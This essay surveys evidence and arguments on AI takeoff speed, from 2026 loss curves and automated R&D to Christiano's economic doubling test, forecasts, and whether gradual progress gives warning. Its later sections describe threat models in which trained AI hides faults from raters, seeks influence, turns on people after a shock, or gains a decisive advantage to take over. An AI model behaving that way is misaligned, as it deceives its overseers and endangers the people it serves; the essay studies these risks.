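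The change looks larger because the old trend was unusually slow. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he adds that GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Some of the 2026 drop in loss therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a bigger model.

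In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the bend. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this part of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research, along with computing power it had not been able to use before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. gw treats this explanation as the default that any alternative must improve on, not as proven. It fits the long flat stretch before the bend better than AI feedback does, because feedback should build up rather than leave loss nearly level for years and then change its slope within a month.

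The measurement has weaknesses too. The private sample is small, and GPT-4o splits text into pieces differently from GPT-4. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worried that the graph's shape came from the way OpenAI measured the loss, though Mowshowitz doubted this. The sample also consists of code, so training on more code could lower the loss without improving the model equally elsewhere.

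Loss also leaves out much of what makes AI useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as the capability of the best models. By that estimate, roughly half of the best models' recent progress came from something other than better prediction.

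According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, METR's researchers found no break in two broad capability indexes to match the one in OpenAI's loss. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss hardly moves. The article puts the acceleration in loss at a factor of four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

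### Where the progress comes from

GPT-4o and o3 fit a wider pattern. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability but almost no change in loss, as Techkoll reports. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning begins. Gains from a new training method strengthen the case for a software explosion, since a company can improve its methods without waiting for new factories. But reinforcement learning on this scale uses much computing power, so the supply of chips could still limit the feedback loop.

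Much of the efficiency gain in pretraining may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the public training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on every combination. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model design for a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these make about a 44-fold gain over six years, or less than a doubling each year. Davidson mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies, though these concern far larger models. AI can help filter text or write new practice problems, but good material might run out, and the simple model's r would not reflect this because it is estimated from past progress.

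### One bend or the first of many

The 2026 measurements show acceleration, but not the kind of break Yudkowsky predicted, in which one system is suddenly far more capable than everything before it. OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply, but the bend has a plausible ordinary cause, and its models' abilities did not change as sharply. It is still unclear whether the acceleration at Anthropic comes from self-improvement.

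Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic had said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), likewise finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had passed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

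The simple model shows why a single doubling of the pace can imply so short a time. If g is the growth rate of software and r is above 1, then:

dg/dt = (1 − 1/r)g²

So 1/g falls in a straight line. If g doubles in a year, 1/g has fallen halfway to zero, and after one more year it will reach zero and growth will become infinite. The exact value of r makes no difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion from METR's findings and puts the current speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

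However, the calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that feedback caused the whole doubling, and METR believes neither. Nostalgebraist raises a more damaging objection in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then kept to the new pace. Anthropic's models also sped up once, by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody thinks that AI agents caused OpenAI's speed-up, and Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

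If a new training method caused the speedup, the trend should bend only once and progress should then continue at a steady, faster pace. A feedback loop with r above 1 would keep accelerating progress, so Anthropic's pace should double again in less time than the first doubling took. METR's record covers only about a year since the bend and includes too few models to show whether the slope is steady or still rising.

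## The economic test: a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano defined slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy, rather than by measures of AI systems such as test scores and prediction error. He considered economic output a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones. In the version he discussed with Yudkowsky, takeoff counts as slow if the world economy doubles over some full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

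One reader noticed that almost any history could satisfy this definition. If output is flat for a decade and then doubles during 2040, it has also doubled over the four years from 2037 to 2040, which began earlier. The definition gives a real prediction only if the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins, which the reader assumed Christiano meant.

The definition also assumes that output will at some point double within a year. Christiano described his opponents as expecting growth to jump from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period at 30 percent in between. Yudkowsky replied that he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone, so economic statistics would never show the 3,000 percent. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI converting the solar system within days counted as the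 one-year doubling. If AI never speeds up growth enough to double output within a year, the test has no result.

### The test on a smooth curve

Christiano expected growth to be hyperbolic. If Y is world output, then:

dY/dt = kY^(1+b)

Here k sets the overall pace, and b sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At b = 0 the economy grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. For any larger b, integrating from Y to 2Y gives the time one doubling takes:

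(1 − 2^−b) ÷ (kbY^b)

Y is twice as large when the next doubling starts, so that doubling takes 2^−b times as long. If one doubling takes exactly a year, the one before it took 2^b years, which is four years or less only if b is at most 2. An economy on this kind of curve therefore passes the test as long as each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before.

| b | Each doubling takes | Doubling times up to the one-year doubling | Growth in the four years before it |
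|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 68% as long as the last | 3.1, 2.1, 1.5, 1 | 4.4-fold |
| 1 | half as long | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 3-fold |
| 2 | a quarter as long | 64, 16, 4, 1 | 2-fold |
| 3 | an eighth as long | 512, 64, 8, 1 | 1.65-fold |

Christiano also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. On these curves, that prediction is equivalent to the four-year and one-year version, because in both the longer doubling takes four times as long as the shorter.

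The test is lenient enough to pass a takeoff that few people would call slow. At b = 2, the economy first doubles over 16 years, growing at about 4.4 percent a year, which most people would consider healthy but ordinary. It then doubles twice more in five years, and the next doubling takes three months.

### Hanson's growth modes

A switch between Hanson's growth modes can fail the test even if every part of the economy grows smoothly. For example, an economy that doubles every 15 years might gain a tiny sector that doubles every month. That sector grows 4,096-fold in a year, so the first one-year doubling of total output begins when the sector is only about 0.02 percent of the size of the old economy, too small to find in the national accounts. Over the four years before that, total output grows by only about 20 percent, nearly all of it from the old economy. Because output hasn't doubled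 in those four years, Christiano's definition counts this as a fast takeoff.

Simply adding the two growth modes together may exaggerate how sudden the change would be. Hanson's formula for joining them has a parameter, a, and the transition is more gradual when a is small. He had estimated a for both earlier transitions. The table uses those estimates for the next transition, starting from an economy that doubles every 15 years.

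| How the new mode joins the old | New doubling time | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition (a = 1) | one month | 20% | fast |
| As sharply as farming did (a = 2.4) | one month | 20% | fast |
| As gradually as industry did (a = 0.094) | one month | 110% | slow, barely |
| As gradually as industry did (a = 0.094) | two weeks | 40% | fast |

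Hanson's forecast therefore passes the test only if the transition is as gradual as the most gradual one in his data and the new growth mode is the slowest he considered likely. His own words suggest a more abrupt change. In the passage Econlib (2008) excerpted, even in the gradual version, output is doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, which leaves little time for a four-year doubling to come first. Hanson also told readers of IEEE Spectrum to expect a "societal discontinuity" more dramatic than those farming and industry brought.

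The best-known gradualist of 2008 probably predicted a fast takeoff in the 2018 sense. His gradualism was about how many people and firms would bring about the change, which the test does not measure.

### One curve or several eras

Whether to expect the economy to pass this test depends partly on which description of past growth fits better. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single hyperbolic curve, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The curve fits the estimates closely, and the farming and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. It reaches infinity in about 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman did not expect infinite output and took the result as a sign that growth is unstable.

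His figures imply that b is about 0.55. The curve gives an output of $500 trillion ten years before it reaches infinity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, about 61 times as much. Output on a hyperbola is proportional to the remaining time raised to the power −1/b, so 10^(1/b) is about 61. Each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the last. If the world economy returned to this curve, it would easily pass Christiano's test.

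Output is now far below the curve, which has it doubling between 2019 and about 2028, or growing around 8 percent a year. Roodman had already found that growth since 1990 was slower than his model predicted from earlier history. During the Industrial Revolution, growth was faster than the model predicted. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was around the 95th percentile of the simulated histories, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Three high results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the past, as Hanson's account of separate eras implies.

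In an earlier extrapolation of this kind, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population in 1960 and predicted, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has just passed. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Davidson's research for Open Philanthropy gives a reason why acceleration stopped. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop ended after about 1880, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. Economic growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI could restore the loop, since a richer economy can build more AI workers, but the historical curve cannot show when that will happen or how quickly.

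In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel doubted that the older data show steady acceleration. He concluded that there was less reason to expect a growth explosion than people had supposed. Using population figures up to 1700, he estimated b at between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero and is therefore compatible with exponential growth before industrialization. But he considered the data too poor to prove much, and leaned towards the view that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for different reasons.

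Christiano replied that the growth rate must have risen long before industrialization. Output grew about fivefold between the first century and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the ten thousand years before that, and no estimate comes close to that. He also suggested how smooth local growth could look like a sudden change of era. A small group that grows faster than everyone else has little effect on the world total until it makes up a large share of the economy.

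This is a good argument against a perfectly steady farming era, but it does not vindicate Roodman's single curve. It also describes the two-sector economy that fails the test when the new sector grows fast enough. Christiano had said he chose the factor of four to exceed any acceleration in the historical record. When someone told him that AI Impacts had found two sharper accelerations in one data set, around the beginning of farming, he agreed that he had been wrong, though he doubted the numbers. The Industrial Revolution was gentler. By one estimate, British output grew 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781 and 2 percent a year from then until the early twentieth century. The doubling time fell from about 116 years to 35, a factor of 3.3, so Britain would narrowly have met the equivalent of Christiano's condition.

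### A boundary at threefold growth

The test's result depends more on how fast AI's own output grows than on the pattern of growth in ancient history. Christiano worked this out in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, which argues that AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on the economy until just before it transforms everything.

Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. Over that year, AI output grows from 100 to 300 percent of human output, and total output grows from 200 to 400 percent of it. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1 percent of human output, so AI alone almost doubles total output over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the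 difference. If human output grows by 3 percent a year, the economy passes the test as long as AI output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year.

Christiano thought AI's output was already growing faster than threefold. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50, though nearly all of it was now for scenarios close to the boundary with slow takeoff. He had also become more confident that progress would be continuous, and his probability for scenarios like a sudden leap by one system had fallen below 10 percent.

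He also gave reasons why the simple model might make takeoff look too fast. The most important was complementarity, meaning that AI and people produce more together than the sum of what each could alone. An AI that can do only short tasks still makes a person who plans long projects more productive, so output rises well before AI can replace that person. Christiano gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that this effect alone would produce a clearly slow takeoff. Another commenter thought complementarity was too weak to matter, because the tasks left to people would hold everything else back.

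However, bottlenecks do not determine whether the economy passes this test. Suppose the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, AI does a share f of them at almost no cost, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. As with automated research, output is then 1/(1 − f) times what it would be without AI. Automating half of all tasks doubles output, and automating half of the remainder doubles it again. If the first step takes four years and the second takes one, the economy passes the test because the four-year doubling comes first.

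Davidson's central estimate, that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to all of them, is almost exactly on the boundary between passing and failing this test. If companies used AI for each task as soon as it was able to do it, and the share of tasks rose in a straight line, the first one-year doubling would begin about a year into this period. By then AI would be doing nearly half the work, and output would be about 1.8 times what it would be without AI. Combined with four years of ordinary growth at 3 percent, output would have slightly more than doubled, provided AI had been doing almost nothing four years earlier. A slightly faster takeoff would fail the test, although progress would be just as continuous.

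### Regulation and slow adoption

This calculation assumes that companies adopt AI immediately. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* treats the takeoff of AI's capabilities separately from the takeoff of its impact, because impact may lag behind capabilities. Yudkowsky emphasized this lag, pointing out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time when approval takes months. According to Astral Codex Ten, he seriously thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. This is possible because regulators can delay sales of the car, while a dangerous AI could act without their approval.

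The usual reply to the objection that regulation will slow AI adoption is that governments tolerate harmful rules that slow growth a little, but would find it much harder to tolerate rules that kept AI from raising growth to 20 or 30 percent a year. Countries that allowed AI would pull ahead, and others would follow. This is convincing if governments have time to see a neighbor getting rich and change their laws. If AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful in two or three years, many would still be debating new laws. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to measuring takeoff by output, even for someone who rejects the argument that AI will take decades to spread.

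Slow adoption does not make a jump in AI's abilities any more likely. An economy could fail the test because AI improved suddenly, or because AI improved steadily but companies were slow to use it. Output figures alone could not show which had happened.

### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, argued that output is a poor guide to the moment that matters most, which he called the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thought it would probably come before growth sped up. To speed up world growth, companies have to design products, build factories and make AI cheaper than human labor, whereas taking political control might require only one system. A political faction could afford an AI adviser that cost a million dollars a day, but no ordinary business could replace its staff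 at that price.

He described two scenarios in which the test is misleading. In the first, AI improves visibly over several years, but new products take so long to spread that growth then jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, which counts as a fast takeoff under the test. In the second, a government gathers the country's computing centers and suddenly produces an AI as capable as a person, at a cost of $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. The AI soon outwits its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one year, which counts as a slow takeoff.

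Kokotajlo also cited European expansion as a precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Christiano answered that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by then. Britain's population had grown by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, fast by the standards of earlier millennia, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. He compared this, on a compressed time scale, to American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with the world becoming visibly strange during those seven years. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

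Kokotajlo's main argument does not depend on this example, because the abilities needed to seize power differ from those needed to make the whole world richer, and either could come first. Christiano's reply does suggest a better statistic, output in the countries where AI is most advanced. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be better than world output, and thought the share prices of AI companies would be better too, though still not good.

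### Goods that AI does not make cheaper

World output combines haircuts, software and steel into one number, and AI will not affect them equally. Suppose people spend half their income on things AI can produce and half on things it cannot, and always want the two in the same proportions. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the same income buys about 1.8 times as much as it did before AI. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the same income buys about twice as much as it did before AI. The thousandfold improvement in AI production between these cases raises measured output by only about a tenth.

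The result changes if people shift their purchases towards goods that have become cheap. If they keep spending half their money on each kind of good, a tenfold fall in price raises output about threefold, and a ten-thousandfold fall raises it a hundredfold. The objection is therefore serious for an economy dominated by housing, care and other things that AI cannot easily supply, but less so if AI creates new products that people want in huge quantities. Robots would also shrink the share of goods that AI cannot produce.

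Christiano conceded that the test's result might depend on the accounting method. Much of AI's early work may be research on AI, and statisticians could value that research at what it cost or at what it will eventually be worth. He thought a fair valuation of human and AI thinking in every field would make a fast takeoff fairly unlikely, and suggested imagining alien accountants who estimate the present value of everything on Earth. No statistical office works that way, so people using the test to settle a dispute would first have to agree on an accounting method.

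### The economy in 2026

By conventional accounting, world output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. That would take average growth of 19 percent a year, and even an eight-year doubling would take 9 percent. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten put the doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of a little under 3 percent a year.

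The United States, where AI investment is largest, is growing faster than that. The government's revised estimate for the third quarter of 2026 put growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, which would double output in about 16 years if it lasted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, so productivity was not growing unusually fast.

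Some of the growth comes from building AI rather than using it. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that data center construction had so far raised American output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money is spent on imports. Including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom, the gain was about 0.6 percent. He called the evidence of productivity gains from AI debatable and not large. If AI had begun to transform the economy in Christiano's sense, the effect would show up mainly in productivity, so these findings count against a four-year doubling being already well under way.

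AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Anthropic's securities filing reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Growth had slowed by then, but the latest quarterly increase of 47 percent, if sustained, would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year.

Christiano proposed in 2023 that people use AI revenue to compare the two views before economic growth speeds up. On the slow view, AI should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before output starts doubling annually. On the fast view, he supposed, a sudden takeoff could begin when AI revenue is anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold range equally likely. The fast view therefore becomes less likely as revenue grows through that range without a sudden takeoff. Anthropic alone now earns at a rate of about $68 billion a year, nearly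 two-thirds of the way through the range on a logarithmic scale. By Christiano's reasoning, this should almost triple the odds of a slow takeoff from what they were before AI had much revenue.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects the decisive AI system to work differently from language models, rejected the calculation. He said his view implied nothing about how much money other kinds of AI would earn, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how fast tritium decays. He argued that translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, so nobody should have been surprised that AI could earn a billion. He thought language models might become as important as the internet and then level off.

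Byrnes is right that Christiano invented the even spread across the range, so the odds should not triple for everyone. But Byrnes's own view requires revenue to level off somewhere, and that view becomes harder to hold each time revenue grows tenfold. A rise from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would be much better evidence than anything so far, since few people on either side doubted that useful software could earn billions.

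Rapid revenue growth supports Christiano's claim that weaker AI is valuable, but it also makes the economy less likely to pass his test. If AI's output keeps growing nearly fivefold a year until it rivals human output, its growth will be well above the 3.2-fold boundary. At 3.2-fold a year, sales of $68 billion would take a little over six years to reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. At the rate of Anthropic's latest quarter, they would take less than five years, and AI would add little to world output until the last two. One company's sales are a crude measure of what AI produces, because some come at rivals' expense and some merely pay for chips and electricity. Growth could also slow long before AI's output rivals human output, as it has already begun to do at Anthropic.

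### Forecasts and short arrival times

Forecasters have become less confident that a four-year doubling will come before a one-year doubling. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked about this since March 2018, in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output*. According to Astral Codex Ten, its users gave the four-year doubling a 69 percent chance of coming first in early 2022, down about four points since Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky. By April 2025 the forecast was 57 percent, and it was the same that October. The related forecast for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one was 61 percent.

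Kiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether world output would double within any four-year interval before 2050, and forecasters gave it 43 percent. Passing the test requires such a doubling, so the 57 percent makes sense only if forecasters were mostly assuming that growth would explode at some point. It is therefore not the overall chance of a slow takeoff. The 43 percent covers both slow and fast takeoffs, because a one-year doubling would normally also count as a doubling within four years. Multiplying 43 percent by 57 percent gives roughly a 25 percent chance of a slow takeoff before 2050, but the estimate is imprecise because different people answered the two questions.

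Statisticians cannot identify the start of a four-year doubling of world output until most of it is over, so one may already have begun. If output grew by 4 percent in 2027 and then by 10, 25 and 40 percent in the following three years, it would double by the end of 2030, but growth in 2027 would look ordinary.

The sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time the economy has to complete a four-year doubling first. Suppose world output grew by 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, and that AI eventually becomes powerful enough to double output in a year. The table gives the growth needed before that point for the economy to pass the test.

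| First one-year doubling begins | Growth needed until then |
|---|---|
| January 2031 | 19% a year from 2027 |
| January 2030 | 25% a year from 2027 |
| January 2029 | 37% a year from 2027 |
| January 2028 | 83% in 2027 |

People who expect AI that powerful within two or three years should therefore expect the economy to fail the test, even if AI improves smoothly. If Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year proved correct, the economy would almost certainly fail the test unless it took several years to respond. Kokotajlo, who expected AI to arrive early, put the chance of a fast takeoff by this definition at about 85 percent.

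Bensinger gave a broader version of the argument, which Yudkowsky endorsed. A four-year doubling requires AI that is strong enough to double the economy but does not lead to superintelligence in less than four years. Developers also have to build it in time, companies have to apply it to a wide range of work, and governments have to let them. Bensinger thought that, on Yudkowsky's view, the chance of all this happening was far below 30 percent. The conditions are partly linked, since a profitable technology attracts both developers and customers. The four-year requirement is the hardest to meet, and it gets harder with each year of ordinary growth for anyone who expects superintelligence by a fixed date, because less time remains for the doubling.

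Someone who thinks AI will reach that level in the late 2030s can still expect a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. Christiano considered the 2030s the most likely decade for transformative AI, and said that people who found a slow takeoff hard to imagine probably had trouble imagining AI taking that long.

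## Whether the world gets warning before powerful AI

Christiano also drew a practical prediction from continuity that doesn't depend on economic statistics. If weaker AI is nearly as useful as powerful AI, then powerful AI will arrive in a world that AI has already visibly changed. People would see the transformation coming well in advance. Researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond, but all of this would have to happen within a few years.

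Whether AI improves suddenly or gradually affects what safety researchers should work on. If AI jumps, the danger may not become much more obvious before the jump, so the few people who already worry about it will have to do most of the work. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will misbehave in ways that annoy customers, and many more engineers will work on the problem for commercial reasons. The people who worried early can then concentrate on what those engineers are likely to miss.

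However, companies have a reason to fix only the faults that somebody notices. Users can tell when a news feed shows them clickbait, which gives its owner a reason to change it, but they may never notice that a feed is slowly misinforming them. Similarly, training a model on people's ratings of its answers rewards it for looking right to the raters, which may teach it to hide faults. Everyday users will still catch many of an AI's ordinary mistakes, but commercial testing is a much weaker safeguard against an AI that is good at appearing helpful.

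### The comparison with Covid

Christiano had written that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky doubted this because of how he expected institutions to behave. In September 2021 he answered that the world was already freaking out about Covid, in a sense, yet American drug regulators still worked at a leisurely pace. He added that governments were not rushing to build more vaccine factories now that rich countries had most of the doses they needed, and that measures people in his own circle would have taken at once were not even being discussed. He suspected Christiano was imagining that the public would react as Christiano himself would.

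Yudkowsky said that this was not an argument for a sudden takeoff, since it applies just as well to a gradual one. He also thought people might mistake early signs of danger for good news. If an AI begins to avoid actions its operators would object to, they may think it is well behaved.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, had made a fuller comparison in 2020, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. A slow takeoff should let institutions learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that they have a problem. Covid had offered all of these chances, and most institutions did not take them. What governments learned from SARS did not carry over to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the disease spread in China, and most failed to stock up on protective equipment or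 build up testing. A month matters because an epidemic that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in that time. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu".

Some readers objected that Covid spread within months, which makes it more like a fast takeoff. Krakovna replied that the response in 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, but that the poor preparation before 2020 was relevant to a slow one. This is a good reply because experts had warned of such an outbreak for many years and preparing would have been cheap. She later added some counterevidence. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant for political reasons, but governments generally responded faster to Omicron, which suggests that institutions can improve with practice against a familiar kind of threat.

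Covid is better evidence that governments act late and clumsily than that they don't act at all. They closed schools and borders, and people were receiving new vaccines within a year. But in a takeoff of only two or three years, acting a year late could be nearly as bad as not acting.

### From one escaping system to many competing ones

Continuity also changed which dangers people needed warning about. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) described how the older case, especially in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, relied on a sudden jump in capability. The jump explained how one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, why people could not correct its aims by trial and error, and why it might hide those aims until it was too late. Anyone who no longer expected a jump needed new reasons to expect a catastrophe.

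In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that AI makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals they really have, such as less crime. A police system might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors might grow rich on paper while their AI advisers manipulate them. People could correct such problems for a while, but eventually the arrangement would become too complicated for them to understand. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others economically and militarily.

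He also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would score well in training, because doing what people want is a good way to gain influence. They would stay useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock made recovery impossible, and then many might fail or turn on people at the same time.

These stories need AI to become more capable than people, but not one AI to become far more capable than all the others. Yudkowsky had already raised this possibility against Hanson in 2008. Continuous takeoff doesn't rule out a single winner either. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave one project at least a 30 percent chance of gaining the ability to take over. He withdrew his main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because a lead measured in months shrinks as everyone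 speeds up.

In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, Sammy Martin thought the older arguments were overextended rather than wrong. They supported the claim that sufficiently capable AI would bring very fast progress, but people had taken this too literally, as a sudden change inside one machine. Ben Garfinkel agreed that the old and new arguments shared the core claim that people could not stop systems more powerful than themselves from pursuing different goals. He thought the difficult part was showing why developers would fail to notice and correct the difference in goals while the systems were still weak. A sudden jump in capability would explain that failure, but without one the argument depends much more on competition and on faults that are hard to see.

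Other writers put more weight on dangers that could arise even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Adamczewski listed deliberate misuse, a greater chance of war between major powers, and competition that gradually wears away human values. None of these requires a sudden jump in AI capabilities. But he noted that they would rarely threaten humanity's survival, and that the people who raised them had worked out their arguments in less detail than Bostrom had.

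Christiano's stories also make his prediction about warning less comforting than it sounds, because AI could visibly change the world without there being a clear alarm. He wrote that there might never be a distinct moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong, since many of them really would be getting richer for a time. And if developers were good at fixing small failures, there might be no medium-sized disaster to provoke a stronger response.

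### Why continuity is not safer in every way

In the discussion of his 2018 essay, Christiano agreed that neither kind of takeoff was strictly easier to survive, because each allows some plans that would fail in the other. A reader had pointed out that making an AI safe probably makes it less capable. If the first powerful AI is safe and far ahead of everything else, it can still prevent anyone from building a dangerous one, even with reduced capability. In a gradual takeoff, safe systems may have to compete with unsafe systems that are already in use and don't have this handicap.

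A sudden danger also gives people an obvious moment to stop and check the risk. Physicists working on the first atomic bomb calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and CERN examined whether its particle collider could cause a catastrophe. Gradual progress has no such moment. Suppose a company improves its AI in a hundred small steps, each with a one in a thousand chance of disaster. No single step seems to justify a long delay, yet the chance of disaster over all hundred is about 10 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Each step that goes well also makes the people who worried about it sound more alarmist, and by the end businesses may depend on the technology too much to give it up.

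A large advantage of small steps is that engineers can study a system only slightly weaker than the next one, and may even use it to help make the next one safe. Outsiders also have a better chance of noticing and restraining a dangerous project. Continuous progress is therefore probably safer overall, but only if someone uses these opportunities.

### Short arrival times as the safest path

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the benefits of a gradual takeoff as a reason to welcome AGI soon. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at the company thought the safest combination was a short wait followed by a slow takeoff. Companies would find it easier to coordinate, and there would be less "compute overhang", meaning existing computing power not yet applied to AI. A large overhang is dangerous because a developer with a new method could suddenly run it on a vast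 number of idle chips.

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two writers outside OpenAI tried to make the best case for this view, though neither was fully convinced. They granted that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, if it were possible. But in 2023 there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western, and most admitted that AI was risky. Waiting might bring in more competitors, some less cautious, and a ban on large training runs would let unused computing power accumulate.

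The case also requires time during the takeoff to be worth more than time before it. That is plausible for safety research, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems only once those systems exist, and for regulation, because governments tend to respond to what they can see. One reader guessed that a pause would gain six months at the existing level of AI and lose three months later, at a higher level. On those figures, the pause is a mistake if a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another reader guessed that, for research on making AI do what people intend, a month during the takeoff was worth ten months before it.

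One objection was that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. A company that hurries may give up years of preparation and still get a sudden takeoff. A reader illustrated this risk with two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is bound to take off fast, and hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the other, overhangs are the main danger, and hurrying raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. The average chance of survival is 25 percent with hurrying and 3 percent without, but nearly all of the difference comes from the invented jump from 5 to 50.

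Hurrying may not even prevent an overhang. If gw's explanation of OpenAI's sudden gains in 2026 is right, the company built up its own overhang for two years while racing its competitors.

The argument for hurrying is also weaker if AI would develop continuously anyway. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later came to expect AGI to arrive through incremental improvement rather than a single breakthrough. If that is true whenever AGI comes, a company does not need to hurry to make progress smooth. To justify hurrying, it would still have to show that waiting makes the takeoff shorter or cooperation harder.

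Others thought that extra years would be useful in themselves. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that a longer wait would let existing AI spread through the economy before an intelligence explosion. Governments might then use it to make better decisions. More people could also use it to spread misinformation or develop biological weapons, but the essay argues that the benefits would outweigh these harms.

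Scott Alexander distrusted the plan partly because it came from OpenAI. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared it to an imagined promise from ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. A company that profits from moving quickly is a poor judge of whether doing so is safe, though the comparison doesn't refute Altman's reasoning.

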